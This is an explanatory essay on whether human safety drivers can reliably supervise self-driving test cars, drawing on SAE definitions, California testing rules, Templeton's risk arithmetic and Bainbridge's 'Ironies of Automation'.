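# Human Safety Drivers in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and the Case Against Relying on Them

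## What a safety driver does during road testing

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving test vehicle, watches the road and the software, and takes control when the software makes a mistake. Companies use safety drivers while the software is unfinished, partly to protect everyone else on the road and partly to find out where the software goes wrong. The protective role is disputed because it requires a person to stay alert while a machine drives. Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, described a related problem in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (2016). In an emergency, he wrote, it is hard to recapture the attention of a driver who has zoned out or fallen asleep while the car drove itself.

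Most companies use safety drivers only during a phase of development. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro began testing their robotaxi (a taxi that needs no human driver) with a driver behind the wheel in December 2025. They obtained a California permit for driverless testing the following May and had started driverless tests by November 2026, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, tested for 14 to 15 months in Atlanta and in Dallas before starting fully autonomous rides there, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026).

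### The automated driving system and the SAE levels

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. This definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The driving task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination. In a typical robotaxi, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) send data to a computer, which detects and classifies the objects around the car, plans a path, and sends commands to the steering and brakes many times a second.

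SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of this work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backup when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1, driver assistance | Person and system share it | Person | Person |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person |
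| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, on request |
| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System |

Levels 1 to 4 apply only under the conditions engineers built the system for, such as certain streets, speeds or kinds of weather. Level 5 applies under any conditions an ordinary human driver could handle.

The person's duty changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must respond when the system issues a takeover request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International compares this with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even though they haven't been monitoring it. From Level 4 upwards the design does not rely on a person. Shladover also separated the top two levels from the others in his Scientific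 American article, calling them "profoundly different" because they operate without human assistance.

### Why a Level 4 prototype needs constant watching

An SAE automation level describes what engineers intend the finished system to do, so a Level 4 system on a test vehicle is still Level 4 even though a test driver has to supervise it. The label is therefore not evidence that a particular prototype can drive without supervision. It also describes the safety driver's role poorly, because the standard classes anyone sitting in a Level 4 car with the system engaged as a passenger with nothing to do.

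A finished Level 4 system should detect when it has failed or is approaching conditions it cannot handle, and then bring the car to a safe state (a "minimal risk condition"), such as a stop at the roadside, without human help. This safeguard covers a dead radar or a failed computer, but if the software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, it registers no fault and the car drives on.

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China who had worked with Level 3 and Level 4 prototypes. The Level 3 cars handed control to the driver when a situation became too hard, while the Level 4 cars pulled over or entered some other safe state. Neither could handle everything on public roads, so drivers of both had to judge, moment by moment, whether the car would manage, and step in before danger arose.

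A prototype could also get through months of shifts without incident and still be far more dangerous than an ordinary motorist. Shladover cites American figures for 2011 in which human drivers had a fatal crash about once every 3.3 million hours and an injury crash about once every 64,000 hours. Someone who drove 2,000 hours a year would need 32 years to reach 64,000 hours.

The resulting task is much like that of someone who owns a car with a Level 2 system. Both must watch continuously, notice errors without an alert, and act at once. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, says of such cases, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Unlike the owner, the safety driver is trained, paid and bound by an employer's rules. The test software is also less settled than the owner's. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that after each update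 they had to work out again what the car could do, often with only a rough outline from the engineers.

### A shift in a test car

The Chinese companies hired drivers for their long experience, quick reactions and good habits. The 26 interviewees averaged 6.8 years of professional driving, and many had driven taxis, trucks or ride-hailing cars. Training lasted from a few weeks to several months. It moved from closed proving grounds to busy streets, where a coach or senior driver supervised the novice. One driver said about half of the group failed the final examinations. American practice looked similar in 2018, when Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* described at least a month of classroom and test-track work. On the track, instructors injected faults, such as making the steering wheel turn hard to the left.

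The test car often drives a fixed loop of public streets, which lets engineers compare how successive software versions handle the same junctions. The driver engages the system and then watches. Companies differ in how close drivers keep their hands to the wheel. The drivers in Axios's account kept their fingers lightly cupped around it and a foot hovering over the pedals. Waymo's drivers in Philadelphia keep their hands off the wheel during autonomous testing but must be ready to grab it at any moment, according to PhillyVoice.

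In a takeover, a person takes control from the automated driving system by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel. In the cars that 23 of the 26 Chinese drivers used, the system then shut down. The car records the takeover, and engineers search the record for signs of defects.

So a takeover is both a safety measure and a piece of data, and the two uses conflict. A driver who brakes at the first odd movement keeps the car safe, but the engineers never learn what the software would have done next. One interviewee's company asked its drivers to be less sensitive for this reason. Another interviewee's company told its drivers to take over promptly and never to test the car's limits. Argo AI, which was then developing self-driving technology for Ford, had what its president, Peter Rander, called a "no heroes" policy, because a driver who lets the car get too close to things will sooner or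 later let it hit one. Waiting also uses up some of the time budget, the time between the first sign that the system has erred and the last moment when the driver can still prevent a crash.

Test crews also have to record what happens on each drive. Axios found in 2018 that safety drivers typically worked in pairs, with one at the wheel and the other in the passenger seat with a laptop, checking the computing system and annotating the drive. They swapped places frequently, and companies usually limited a turn in the driver's seat to about two hours. The Chinese companies sent out a driver either alone or with one or more engineers, and a stint at the wheel typically lasted no more than an hour. Depending on the company, the driver might also record data, help with debugging or maintain hardware. Without a second person to take notes while the car is moving, the driver has to fit note-taking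 around monitoring the drive.

### Where the supervising person sits

From the driver's seat, a safety driver can reach the steering wheel and pedals and has a clear view ahead. Waymo is not currently allowed to operate its cars in Philadelphia without a safety driver behind the wheel.

A safety monitor has the same duty as a safety driver but doesn't sit in the driver's seat. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put monitors in the front passenger seat. They could press a button to stop the car but had no wheel or pedals in front of them, so they were poorly placed to steer around anything. In January 2026, Tesla began offering a limited number of rides in Austin with no monitor in the car, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026).

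At least some of those monitors had moved to other cars. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) points to a rider's video of the new service, in which other cars with monitors inside accompanied the robotaxis. A person in a following car has a good view of the traffic around the robotaxi but a worse view of what is directly in front of it. Any command from the following car has to travel over a wireless link.

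A remote operator does not have to be near the car. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater that entered service in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or gas pedal, so nobody aboard can drive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Musk*, an account of the company's 2026 shareholders' meeting, reports that if a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla can have a remote operator drive it out. SAE International calls this remote driving and distinguishes it from remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice while the automated system keeps driving. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant might see through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed.

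Both of these remote workers step in after the car has stopped. To catch a mistake while the car is moving, a remote worker would have to watch live video for the whole trip, doing the same job as a safety monitor but with a transmission delay.

### Layers of defence

Engineers in hazardous industries place several safeguards one behind another, so that when one fails another can still prevent the accident. In a test car the innermost safeguard is the automated driving system's own ability to detect and avoid things. Behind it there may be several more:

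- the fallback that brings the car to a minimal risk condition;
- a "failure mitigation strategy", SAE International's term for a separate vehicle function that stops the car in its path if the driving system has broken down altogether;
- automatic emergency braking, which intervenes for a moment when a collision is near;
- the safety driver.

Some companies add a driver monitoring system, which uses cameras or sensors to detect whether the safety driver is watching the road and warns them if they are not. SAE International considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, since a Level 4 system can by definition reach a minimal risk condition without human help. That reasoning does not apply to a prototype, because it is still being tested for that ability.

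Layers of protection are valuable because their failure rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driving system mishandles one hazard in 10,000, emergency braking misses one in ten of those, and the safety driver misses one in ten of the hazards that braking missed. One hazard in a million then ends in a crash. Without emergency braking, the crash rate rises to one in 100,000. If the driver is also looking at a phone, as apparently happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, it rises to one in 10,000.

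This arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, but their failures often share a cause. Low sun that dazzles a camera can cause both the driving system and any emergency braking that depends on that camera to fail. In vehicles built only for driverless use, SAE International counts emergency braking as part of the automated driving system, not as a standalone feature, so an independent check exists only if the company has built one in.

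A safety driver is one safeguard among several if something else would still stop the car when the driver looks away, and the last line of defence if all the others have failed or been switched off. Engineers can put the driver in that position through a design choice, for instance by disabling the factory-fitted emergency braking so that it does not interfere with their own software. The driver's role can also change from one hazard to the next, with no warning from the car. If a sensor fails, the fallback may stop the car before the driver reacts. If the software misclassifies a pedestrian, the fallback does not start, and if the emergency braking is off or makes the same error, only the driver can stop the car.

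Psychologists describe two ways a safety driver's monitoring weakens. Vigilance decrement is the measured decline in detecting rare signals the longer a person watches. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has worked reliably so far. Limiting a stint to an hour or two directly addresses vigilance decrement, but it probably does less about complacency, which can build up over weeks of uneventful driving.

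## The case for putting a person behind the wheel

Defenders of safety drivers mostly accept that the drivers' attention slips. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, granted that testing prototypes on public roads puts people at risk and that neither the cars nor their safety drivers would be perfect. He thought the useful question was how much risk the testing adds and whether the public should tolerate it.

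### The learner driver

Templeton's main example of a risk the public already tolerates is the teenage learner. A learner starts in a car park, soon runs out of things to practise there, and moves onto real streets beside an adult. Many driving-school cars have a second brake pedal for the instructor, and Templeton remembered swerving away from a passing car and his instructor using it. After a test Templeton considered ridiculously simple, the teenager drives alone and remains reckless for several years. Society puts up with this because it has no other way of turning teenagers into experienced drivers.

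A self-driving car follows much the same path as a teenage driver, from the test track to the street with a supervisor on board. Templeton thought the public had one reason to be more patient with the car, because engineers can copy each improvement into every car in the fleet, while a teenager's learning improves only that teenager's driving.

He also noted where the comparison works against the companies. They have budgets of billions of dollars, so they can afford a safer method if one exists. People learn faster than robots and start out much better at perception and decisions. Supervising a robot also takes far longer than a course of driving lessons, and concentrating gets harder as the car improves.

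Another weakness is that an instructor can often see a learner's mistake coming, having once made the same ones, whereas software fails in less familiar ways. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, observed in Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots* that accidents involving self-driving cars look strange to people. Most human drivers brake before a collision, but a car whose sensors have detected nothing does not react.

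### Working out how much risk

Templeton proposed treating the car and its safety driver as one system and measuring how well the pair performs. Their crash rate is how often the car needs help multiplied by the fraction of those times the driver fails to give it. This can be compared with the rate for ordinary motorists, who he estimates have an injury accident about once every 2 million miles and a fatal one about once every 80 million. If the pair does as well, a test car endangers the public about as much as a pizza delivery car does, and people accept that risk for a small benefit.

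Templeton cited two figures for how often the cars needed help. Uber's reportedly needed it every 13 miles, while Google had once reported 80,000 miles. A pessimistic assumption is that, without help, every one of those occasions would have ended in an accident serious enough for a police report. By Templeton's figures, ordinary drivers have such an accident about every 500,000 miles. To match them, a safety driver in the Uber car could miss no more than one error in about 38,000, while one in the Google car could miss one in six.

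So a driver has fewer errors to catch in a better car, which strengthens the case for safety drivers if they stay equally watchful. Templeton doubted that they would. If the software makes a tenth as many errors but the driver is more than ten times as likely to miss each one, the car and driver together are more dangerous than before. He thought there might be a "valley of danger", in which a system is good enough to make even professionals complacent but not good enough to drive unsupervised.

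This led him to the odd conclusion that crude software may be safer to supervise than good software. Ordinary cruise control is so crude that drivers have to correct it every few miles, so they stay alert and rarely forget to brake when traffic slows ahead. He was therefore not persuaded that companies should perfect their cars before bringing them onto public streets.

Templeton expected the car's errors and the driver's lapses to be roughly independent, or even to coincide less often than they would by chance, because software struggles most in complicated traffic, where a person watches most closely. This seems plausible at a crowded junction, but less so on an empty road at night, where a driver has little reason to expect trouble.

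The weak point in the calculation is the driver's miss rate, for which Templeton had no measurement. He wrote that it might be one in 100, 1,000 or 100,000, and recommended testing people on the road or in driving simulators to find out. Those guesses differ by a factor of a thousand, and only the lowest would be good enough for a car that needs help every 13 miles.

### Why companies test on real roads

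Ragunathan Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that companies cannot finish driverless-car software in a simulator. He had helped lead the university's work on Boss, the driverless car that won a 2007 race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In March 2018, just after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, he told Scientific American that much testing can happen in simulation but that this "goes only so far", because a simulator cannot faithfully reproduce the unpredictable situations a car will meet. He thought road testing was the only way for the technology to truly improve.

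Templeton gave more technical reasons. To simulate a drive, engineers have to simulate what the sensors would have picked up. He thought this was almost impossible for radar and close to impossible to do perfectly for lidar, while simulated camera images looked like a good video game.

Engineers can also use shadow driving, in which a person drives a car fitted with the full set of sensors. They later feed the recordings to the software to see where it would have acted differently. But once the software would have braked or turned and the person did not, the recording no longer matches what would have happened next. Engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator from that point, but then they again face the problem of simulating the sensors.

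Some of Templeton's readers disagreed. Michael DeKort, a critic of public-road testing, replied that companies should do at least 99.99% of the work in simulation, using the more exacting simulators from aerospace and defence. He expected thousands of accidents if companies taught software to handle dangerous situations on real roads. Another reader suggested parking a fire engine on a private track, driving a sensor-equipped car towards it under many conditions, and checking whether the software recognised it.

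The fire-engine proposal is good, and it shows that companies can test for known hazards without putting the public at risk. It does not help with hazards nobody has thought of, which were Rajkumar's concern. Templeton's remarks about simulated sensors are from 2018 and are probably the most outdated part of the argument. He also argued that nobody would trust a car with no record on real roads, however well it had done in simulation, and better simulators do not remove that reason.

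All this supports road testing, but it supports using a safety driver only in the sense that, if an unfinished car has to be on the road, it seems better to have someone in it who can brake than to have no one. Rajkumar expected that person to take over mostly in conditions known to be difficult, such as snow covering the lane markings or a city centre full of weaving taxis and jaywalkers. Gary Marchant, a professor of technology law at Arizona State University, told the same magazine that the operator has to take control before the car meets something it cannot handle. He thought a last-minute rescue was unlikely to succeed because most accidents are sudden. The case for safety drivers is therefore stronger when the driver can anticipate the trouble.

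### Employees and car owners

Templeton acknowledged that Tesla's Autopilot, which adds lane-keeping to cruise control, had led some owners to ignore the road. Safety drivers have much the same task, so they might stop watching too.

Defenders of safety drivers answer that an employer can control much that a carmaker cannot control in a customer's car. A company can choose drivers with clean records, teach them where the current software fails, keep their turns at the wheel short, and dismiss anyone who looks away. An owner, by contrast, has usually bought the system to make driving less work and uses it for the whole trip, even when tired.

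Templeton stressed the value of a second crew member. With a colleague watching the road and ready to shout, the driver can look away for a couple of seconds or shift in the seat, and he thought such short breaks wise in any monotonous job. Company also makes the work less boring. He thought a driver was unlikely to zone out completely next to a colleague, so a crew of two should miss fewer errors than one person.

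These are sensible reasons to expect professionals to do better, though Templeton offered no data on how much better. They also depend on working conditions, which a company under pressure to save money can change. A safety driver working a long shift alone in the car loses much of the advantage over an owner.

### How California wrote the driver into its rules

A 2012 statute required California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for operating autonomous vehicles safely, with or without a driver inside, according to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). The first testing rules, which Shladover helped develop, took effect in September 2014 and required a safety driver in every car. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reproduced them in full. The state approved their latest replacement, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, in April 2026.

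| | 2014 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a test driver | An employee, contractor or designee of the company, with three years' licensed driving, at most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | The same, but the company must immediately remove a driver who stops meeting the conditions |
| Where the person sits | Driver's seat | Driver's seat, meaning any position in the vehicle from which a person can perform the whole driving task |
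| Training | The system's abilities and limits, including practice at the wheel; defensive driving, including recovery from hazards; teaching suited to the driver's experience and the system's maturity | The same, and the company must report material changes to the course within 10 business days |
| Crash reports | Within 10 days | On the timetable set by the federal road safety agency |
| Takeover reports | Yearly summary | Monthly, covering every takeover in response to a system failure |
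| Testing with nobody in the driver's seat | No permit available | Available after 50,000 miles with a test driver, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles |

The driver's basic duty has changed little. Both versions call for someone who can take physical control at any time and knows the technology's limitations. Both also require a company to test under controlled conditions before testing on public roads, so the state has never treated the driver as a substitute for preparation. In any car whose permit requires a test driver, the definition of the driver's seat would rule out an arrangement like Tesla's first one in Austin, where the monitor sat in the passenger seat.

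The biggest change was to the driver's place in a longer process. In December 2015 the DMV proposed rules that required a human driver at all times and prohibited cars without a steering wheel or pedals, but it dropped both ideas the following year, as Automotive Fleet reported. The 2018 version, also titled *Order to Adopt*, created a permit for testing with nobody in the driver's seat. By 2025, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), 31 manufacturers were testing with drivers and six had permission to test without them.

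The 2026 rules made supervised testing mandatory for every company. A manufacturer starts with a safety driver, moves on to driverless testing and only then applies to run a commercial service, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. If a company's driverless testing has problems, the department may order it to put a test driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions. California's regulators evidently think a person in the car makes it safer.

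Regulators have been less demanding about how the test driver stays alert. The 2026 testing rules limit working hours only for test drivers of heavy vehicles, who must follow the same hours-of-service regulations as other commercial drivers. Companies must explain how they will reduce fatigue among remote drivers, but not among test drivers in ordinary cars. The rules also don't require a second crew member or a camera trained on the driver. Industry bodies have written fuller training standards, and a careful company may take all of these precautions anyway.

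The reporting rules have a similar gap. In 2014 California asked companies how quickly their drivers took control after an alert that the technology had failed. The monthly takeover report introduced in 2026 covers the time, place and cause of each event, but not the driver's response time. Takeovers reveal errors that drivers caught, and crashes reveal some that they missed. When a driver misses an error and nothing happens, there may be no report, so no one can work out the miss rate for Templeton's calculation from the public record.

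### Tesla's comments on the San Francisco blackout

In 2026, Tesla made a newer argument for human supervision to a different regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies that carry paying passengers. The commission was reviewing its rules for autonomous taxis and asked companies about a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. Waymo had designed its cars to request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing an intersection in a blackout, and that day there were more requests than its staff could handle.

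In comments dated 30 January, Tesla (2026) wrote that its own cars had completed every ride without interruption. Each had a safety driver in the driver's seat supervising Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's Level 2 system. Tesla attributed the uninterrupted rides to the software's training, which taught it to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and added that the driver could have overridden the system at any time.

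In a second set of comments, dated 13 February, Tesla (2026) contrasted the two fleets' performance in the blackout, wrote that Waymo's stoppages raised "important questions relating to fleet reliability", and described the training and background checks of its remote operators. Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* reported that Tesla was now arguing that several layers of human supervision were more reliable than Waymo's driverless service, but Tesla never stated this outright in the filing. Tesla's phrase "added layer of redundancy" comes from a footnote about Austin, where remote operators in California back up those in Texas, so it does not describe a second layer behind the drivers in California.

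The blackout still provides a good argument for putting a driver in each car. When a single event confuses every car at once, a shared pool of remote workers can run out of people, while in-car drivers avoid this problem because each has only one car to handle. Electrek objected that Tesla's cars kept going because humans were driving them. Tesla did not say how many times drivers took over that day, so outsiders can't tell how much credit belongs to the drivers and how much to the software.

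The blackout is also better evidence about keeping traffic moving than about preventing crashes. A driver approaching a dark junction can see the problem ahead and slow down to think. Getting through the blackout did not require drivers to catch a sudden mistake at speed.

Tesla's California drivers fall outside the state's test-driver rules because state law does not count a car that needs active human monitoring as autonomous. Tesla urged the commission to keep such cars outside its autonomous vehicle programmes. According to Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026), a commission official confirmed that Tesla holds the same kind of permit as a limousine operator and does not have to file the safety reports that Waymo files. Tesla told the commission that it already trains its drivers in the classroom and at the wheel, then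 audits them, and that it would not oppose a separate training requirement.

### What the case assumes about the driver

The defence depends on several claims about people, all of which researchers can test:

- A trained driver keeps noticing the software's errors until the end of a stint, even after weeks with very few errors to notice.
- A driver who notices an error usually has enough time left to prevent the crash, including when the error comes without warning.
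- Selection, training and short stints make safety drivers miss substantially fewer errors than car owners do.
- As the software improves, its errors become rarer faster than the driver becomes likelier to miss them.
- A test car and its safety driver, taken together, crash no more often than an ordinary motorist on the same roads.

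## The case against relying on the person

Critics of safety drivers doubt that even a careful, well-trained person can do the job for long. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When automation works well, the person supervising it has almost nothing to do.
2. People with almost nothing to do stop paying attention, however conscientious they are.
3. Some failures come without warning and leave a few seconds or less in which to act.
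4. The person is therefore likely to be least ready when a takeover matters most.

Two former Uber test drivers described to CityLab (2018) how their attention slipped. One said that after an hour or two without a takeover, he would start to think he could look away because the car would react to anything that happened. The other, Ryan Kelley, said that hours into a night shift he sometimes didn't trust himself in the car. Uber had dismissed both men for safety infractions, which Kelley disputed in his case, so neither is a neutral witness. But the first man was dismissed for using his phone while the car was moving, which if anything makes his account more believable.

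The argument explains why a driver's miss rate should rise as the software improves, but not by how much, so we can't tell from it alone whether a test car and its driver are more dangerous together than an ordinary motorist. It also depends on a good share of failures happening when the road seems quiet. If most of them happened in heavy traffic, where drivers are alert anyway, as Templeton expected, the conclusion would be much weaker.

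### Bainbridge's ironies

The reasoning predates the self-driving car. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied it to industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect, and she found a series of them in the way engineers automate.

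Engineers often automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, but Bainbridge noted that design errors can also be a major source of operating problems. An engineer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves them every task that nobody has worked out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, perhaps with little support for doing them. In a test car, the safety driver must deal with whatever the software can't, including situations its engineers never thought of.

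People who only watch also lose the skill to step in. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching, Bainbridge wrote, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. This worry applies less to today's safety drivers, who generally bring years of ordinary driving to the job.

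A sudden takeover also leaves little time to find out what is going on. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system must act on minimal information. A safety driver who looks up from a phone may not know whether a cyclist is alongside, and so whether it is safe to swerve.

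Bainbridge thought people were bad at watching for trouble as well as at taking over. Citing experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She proposed having an automatic alarm do the watching. But then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators don't effectively monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her half-hour figure is not a time limit for safety drivers, because far more happens on a city street than on a steady dial.

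Bainbridge considered it a more serious irony that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. That is a poor check if the company automated because human judgement wasn't good enough, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible.

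This irony applies to driving less well than the others do. A car still in development often drives worse than the person watching it, and that person can see it heading for a cyclist without having to follow its calculations. It is harder for the safety driver to know whether the car has detected the cyclist and is about to brake, and waiting to find out uses up the time available to intervene.

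Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control. In a car, steering that kept correcting for a drifting sensor could seem normal to the driver until the correction was no longer enough. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Engineers often count it as an advantage that people's performance tends to decline gradually under strain, but she thought a machine that someone has to monitor should not decline the same way.

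She also described monitoring as a very boring but very responsible job that gives operators no chance to acquire or maintain the skills it requires. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She also found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

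The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. For a self-driving car company, this would mean spending more to train each safety driver as the software improves, even though the driver seems to be doing less.

Bainbridge wanted to keep operators. She suggested having them take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice in a realistic simulator, and drilling some responses until they were almost automatic. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

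Some failures happen too fast for a person to step in. In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, there must be a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Her example was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at 40 miles an hour can present the same problem. This is probably the paper's strongest argument against relying on safety drivers, because it applies even when the driver is alert.

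### Shladover on drivers as a fallback

Shladover's doubts came mostly from questions about cars that companies would sell to the public. In a November 2014 talk in Tokyo, *Development of California Regulations for Testing and Operation of Automated Driving Systems*, he said that California law required an autonomous vehicle to be able to come to a complete stop if its operator didn't take control. He noted that this effectively prohibited many Level 3 systems.

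In Tokyo in October 2015, Shladover discussed the psychology of drivers at each level of automation (*Human Factors Challenges for Driving Automation Systems*, 2015). At Level 1 he expected no loss of vigilance, because the driver still has to control either the steering or the speed. At Level 2 the system controls both, and he predicted that drivers would lose vigilance, overestimate the system and be tempted to do other things. At Level 3 he had "serious doubts" that a car could regain the attention of an inattentive, distracted or sleeping driver within a few seconds. He also noted that the driver would have to take over in the most challenging emergencies, which is close to Bainbridge's point about skill.

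By the time he wrote his 2016 article in Scientific American, representatives of some carmakers had told him they would not attempt Level 3 because the problem was too hard. He thought it conceivable that Level 3 would never arrive except in slow traffic jams, where the worst collision would be a minor bump. He expected faster progress at Level 4 in restricted environments, partly because a Level 4 car does not depend on "a fallible human for backup".

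He was more critical of the companies in an interview for GoAuto's *Hard yards ahead for developers of driverless tech* (2017). He said several people had died in Teslas because publicity had misled them about a system that was only Level 2, and they had failed to supervise it. He also said that an automated car travelling at 100 km/h would have to respond within a tenth of a second to prevent a serious problem, whereas airline pilots at altitude have tens of seconds. Nobody can react in a tenth of a second, so even an attentive driver would be too late in such an emergency. His figure does not apply to the many road hazards that develop more slowly.

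Shladover gave another talk, *Practical Challenges to Deploying Highly Automated Vehicles*, in Gothenburg in May 2018, two months after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. He listed among the difficulties of highly automated driving that the driver is "not available to act as the fall-back" (Shladover, 2018). He was describing a condition of the design. If nobody in the car is responsible for driving, the software has to handle both its own faults and whatever happens outside. He wanted it to detect and deal with control faults within a tenth of a second.

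In the same talk, he recommended putting Level 1 and Level 2 systems on the road immediately, while developing higher automation within tight limits and gradually relaxing them. So although he expected Level 2 drivers to lose vigilance, he did not think this was enough reason to keep the systems off the market.

### Shladover on paid test drivers

*Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* (2014), by Shladover and Christopher Nowakowski, his colleague at the Berkeley research programme PATH, directly discusses paid test drivers. It also describes how PATH advised the state on its testing rules. The DMV had no experience of regulating complicated technology, and there were no technical standards it could borrow. PATH put together a team of six, held a workshop for almost 200 people in the summer of 2013, met developers in the San Francisco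 Bay Area and formed a panel of industry experts.

The legislature had already required test cars to have a qualified test driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The department needed the team to explain how to recognise a good driver, a good training course and a good testing programme.

Nowakowski and Shladover expected the cars to fail during testing, so they wrote that the safety of a test programme depended less on the technology than on the combination of test driver and vehicle. The manufacturers' programmes shared several features, including responsible drivers, good training, and written safety procedures that people followed. Because the systems under test were too varied for a single set of requirements, Nowakowski and Shladover recommended that the department review applications case by case.

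This is a much more favourable view of the human in the car than Shladover took in Tokyo in 2015, partly because it concerns a test driver rather than a Level 3 owner. Unlike the owner, a test driver has to watch all the time and has passed a selection process. The California rules also kept the two groups apart. Each permit covered specific cars and specific drivers, and Shladover noted in his 2014 talk that the rules made no provision for tests with "naïve" drivers, meaning untrained members of the public.

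In 2017 he gave GoAuto another reason for accepting supervised testing. California had asked PATH to design an acceptance test for automated cars, similar to the exam a new driver takes. PATH replied that this was impossible, because a test thorough enough to give high assurance of safety would be too complex to manage. The state therefore concentrated on making the testing itself safe. If no exam can show in advance that a car is ready, someone has to watch it while it gains experience, or it has to stay off public roads.

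Shladover predicted that Level 2 drivers would lose vigilance because the system steers and controls speed. A safety driver's car does the same, so his reasoning seems to apply to safety drivers too. Wages and training may slow the decline, but he gave no reason to think they prevent it.

In his 2018 talk, Shladover estimated that Waymo's cars went about 5,600 miles between critical events in 2017, apparently based on the company's simulations of what would have happened without a takeover. He put human drivers at perhaps 300,000 miles between crashes of any kind. These rough figures imply that, if every critical event would otherwise have become a crash, Waymo's test drivers could miss only about one in 54 and still match ordinary motorists. That standard is far stricter than the one in six that Templeton's older figures imply for the Google project that became Waymo. But it is not obviously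 beyond an attentive person, so Shladover could consistently believe that test drivers are fallible and still make testing much safer.

Shladover and Nowakowski (2019), in *Regulatory challenges for road vehicle automation*, argued that as automated systems take over monitoring and control, responsibility for crashes will have to shift from individual drivers towards manufacturers. This argument does not easily apply to test drivers, because their job is still to monitor the system. Shladover's warnings about owners support a case against relying on safety drivers, but that case is an inference from his work, and it would be wrong to present him as an opponent of safety drivers.

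### Cummings, Leonard and Gerdes

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who then directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, was more pessimistic about backup drivers. In the interview *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, Martin (2018) asked her about the Arizona crash and how to keep drivers off their phones. She concluded that it was "pretty hopeless". People want mental activity, she said, and will find something to do if too little is going on.

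Taking away the phone would not be enough, in her view, because people find it almost painful to sit waiting for something bad to happen. Most drivers have at some point missed an exit because they were deep in thought, even though their eyes were on the road. This is a serious objection to relying on a driver monitoring system, because a camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether the driver has taken in what is there.

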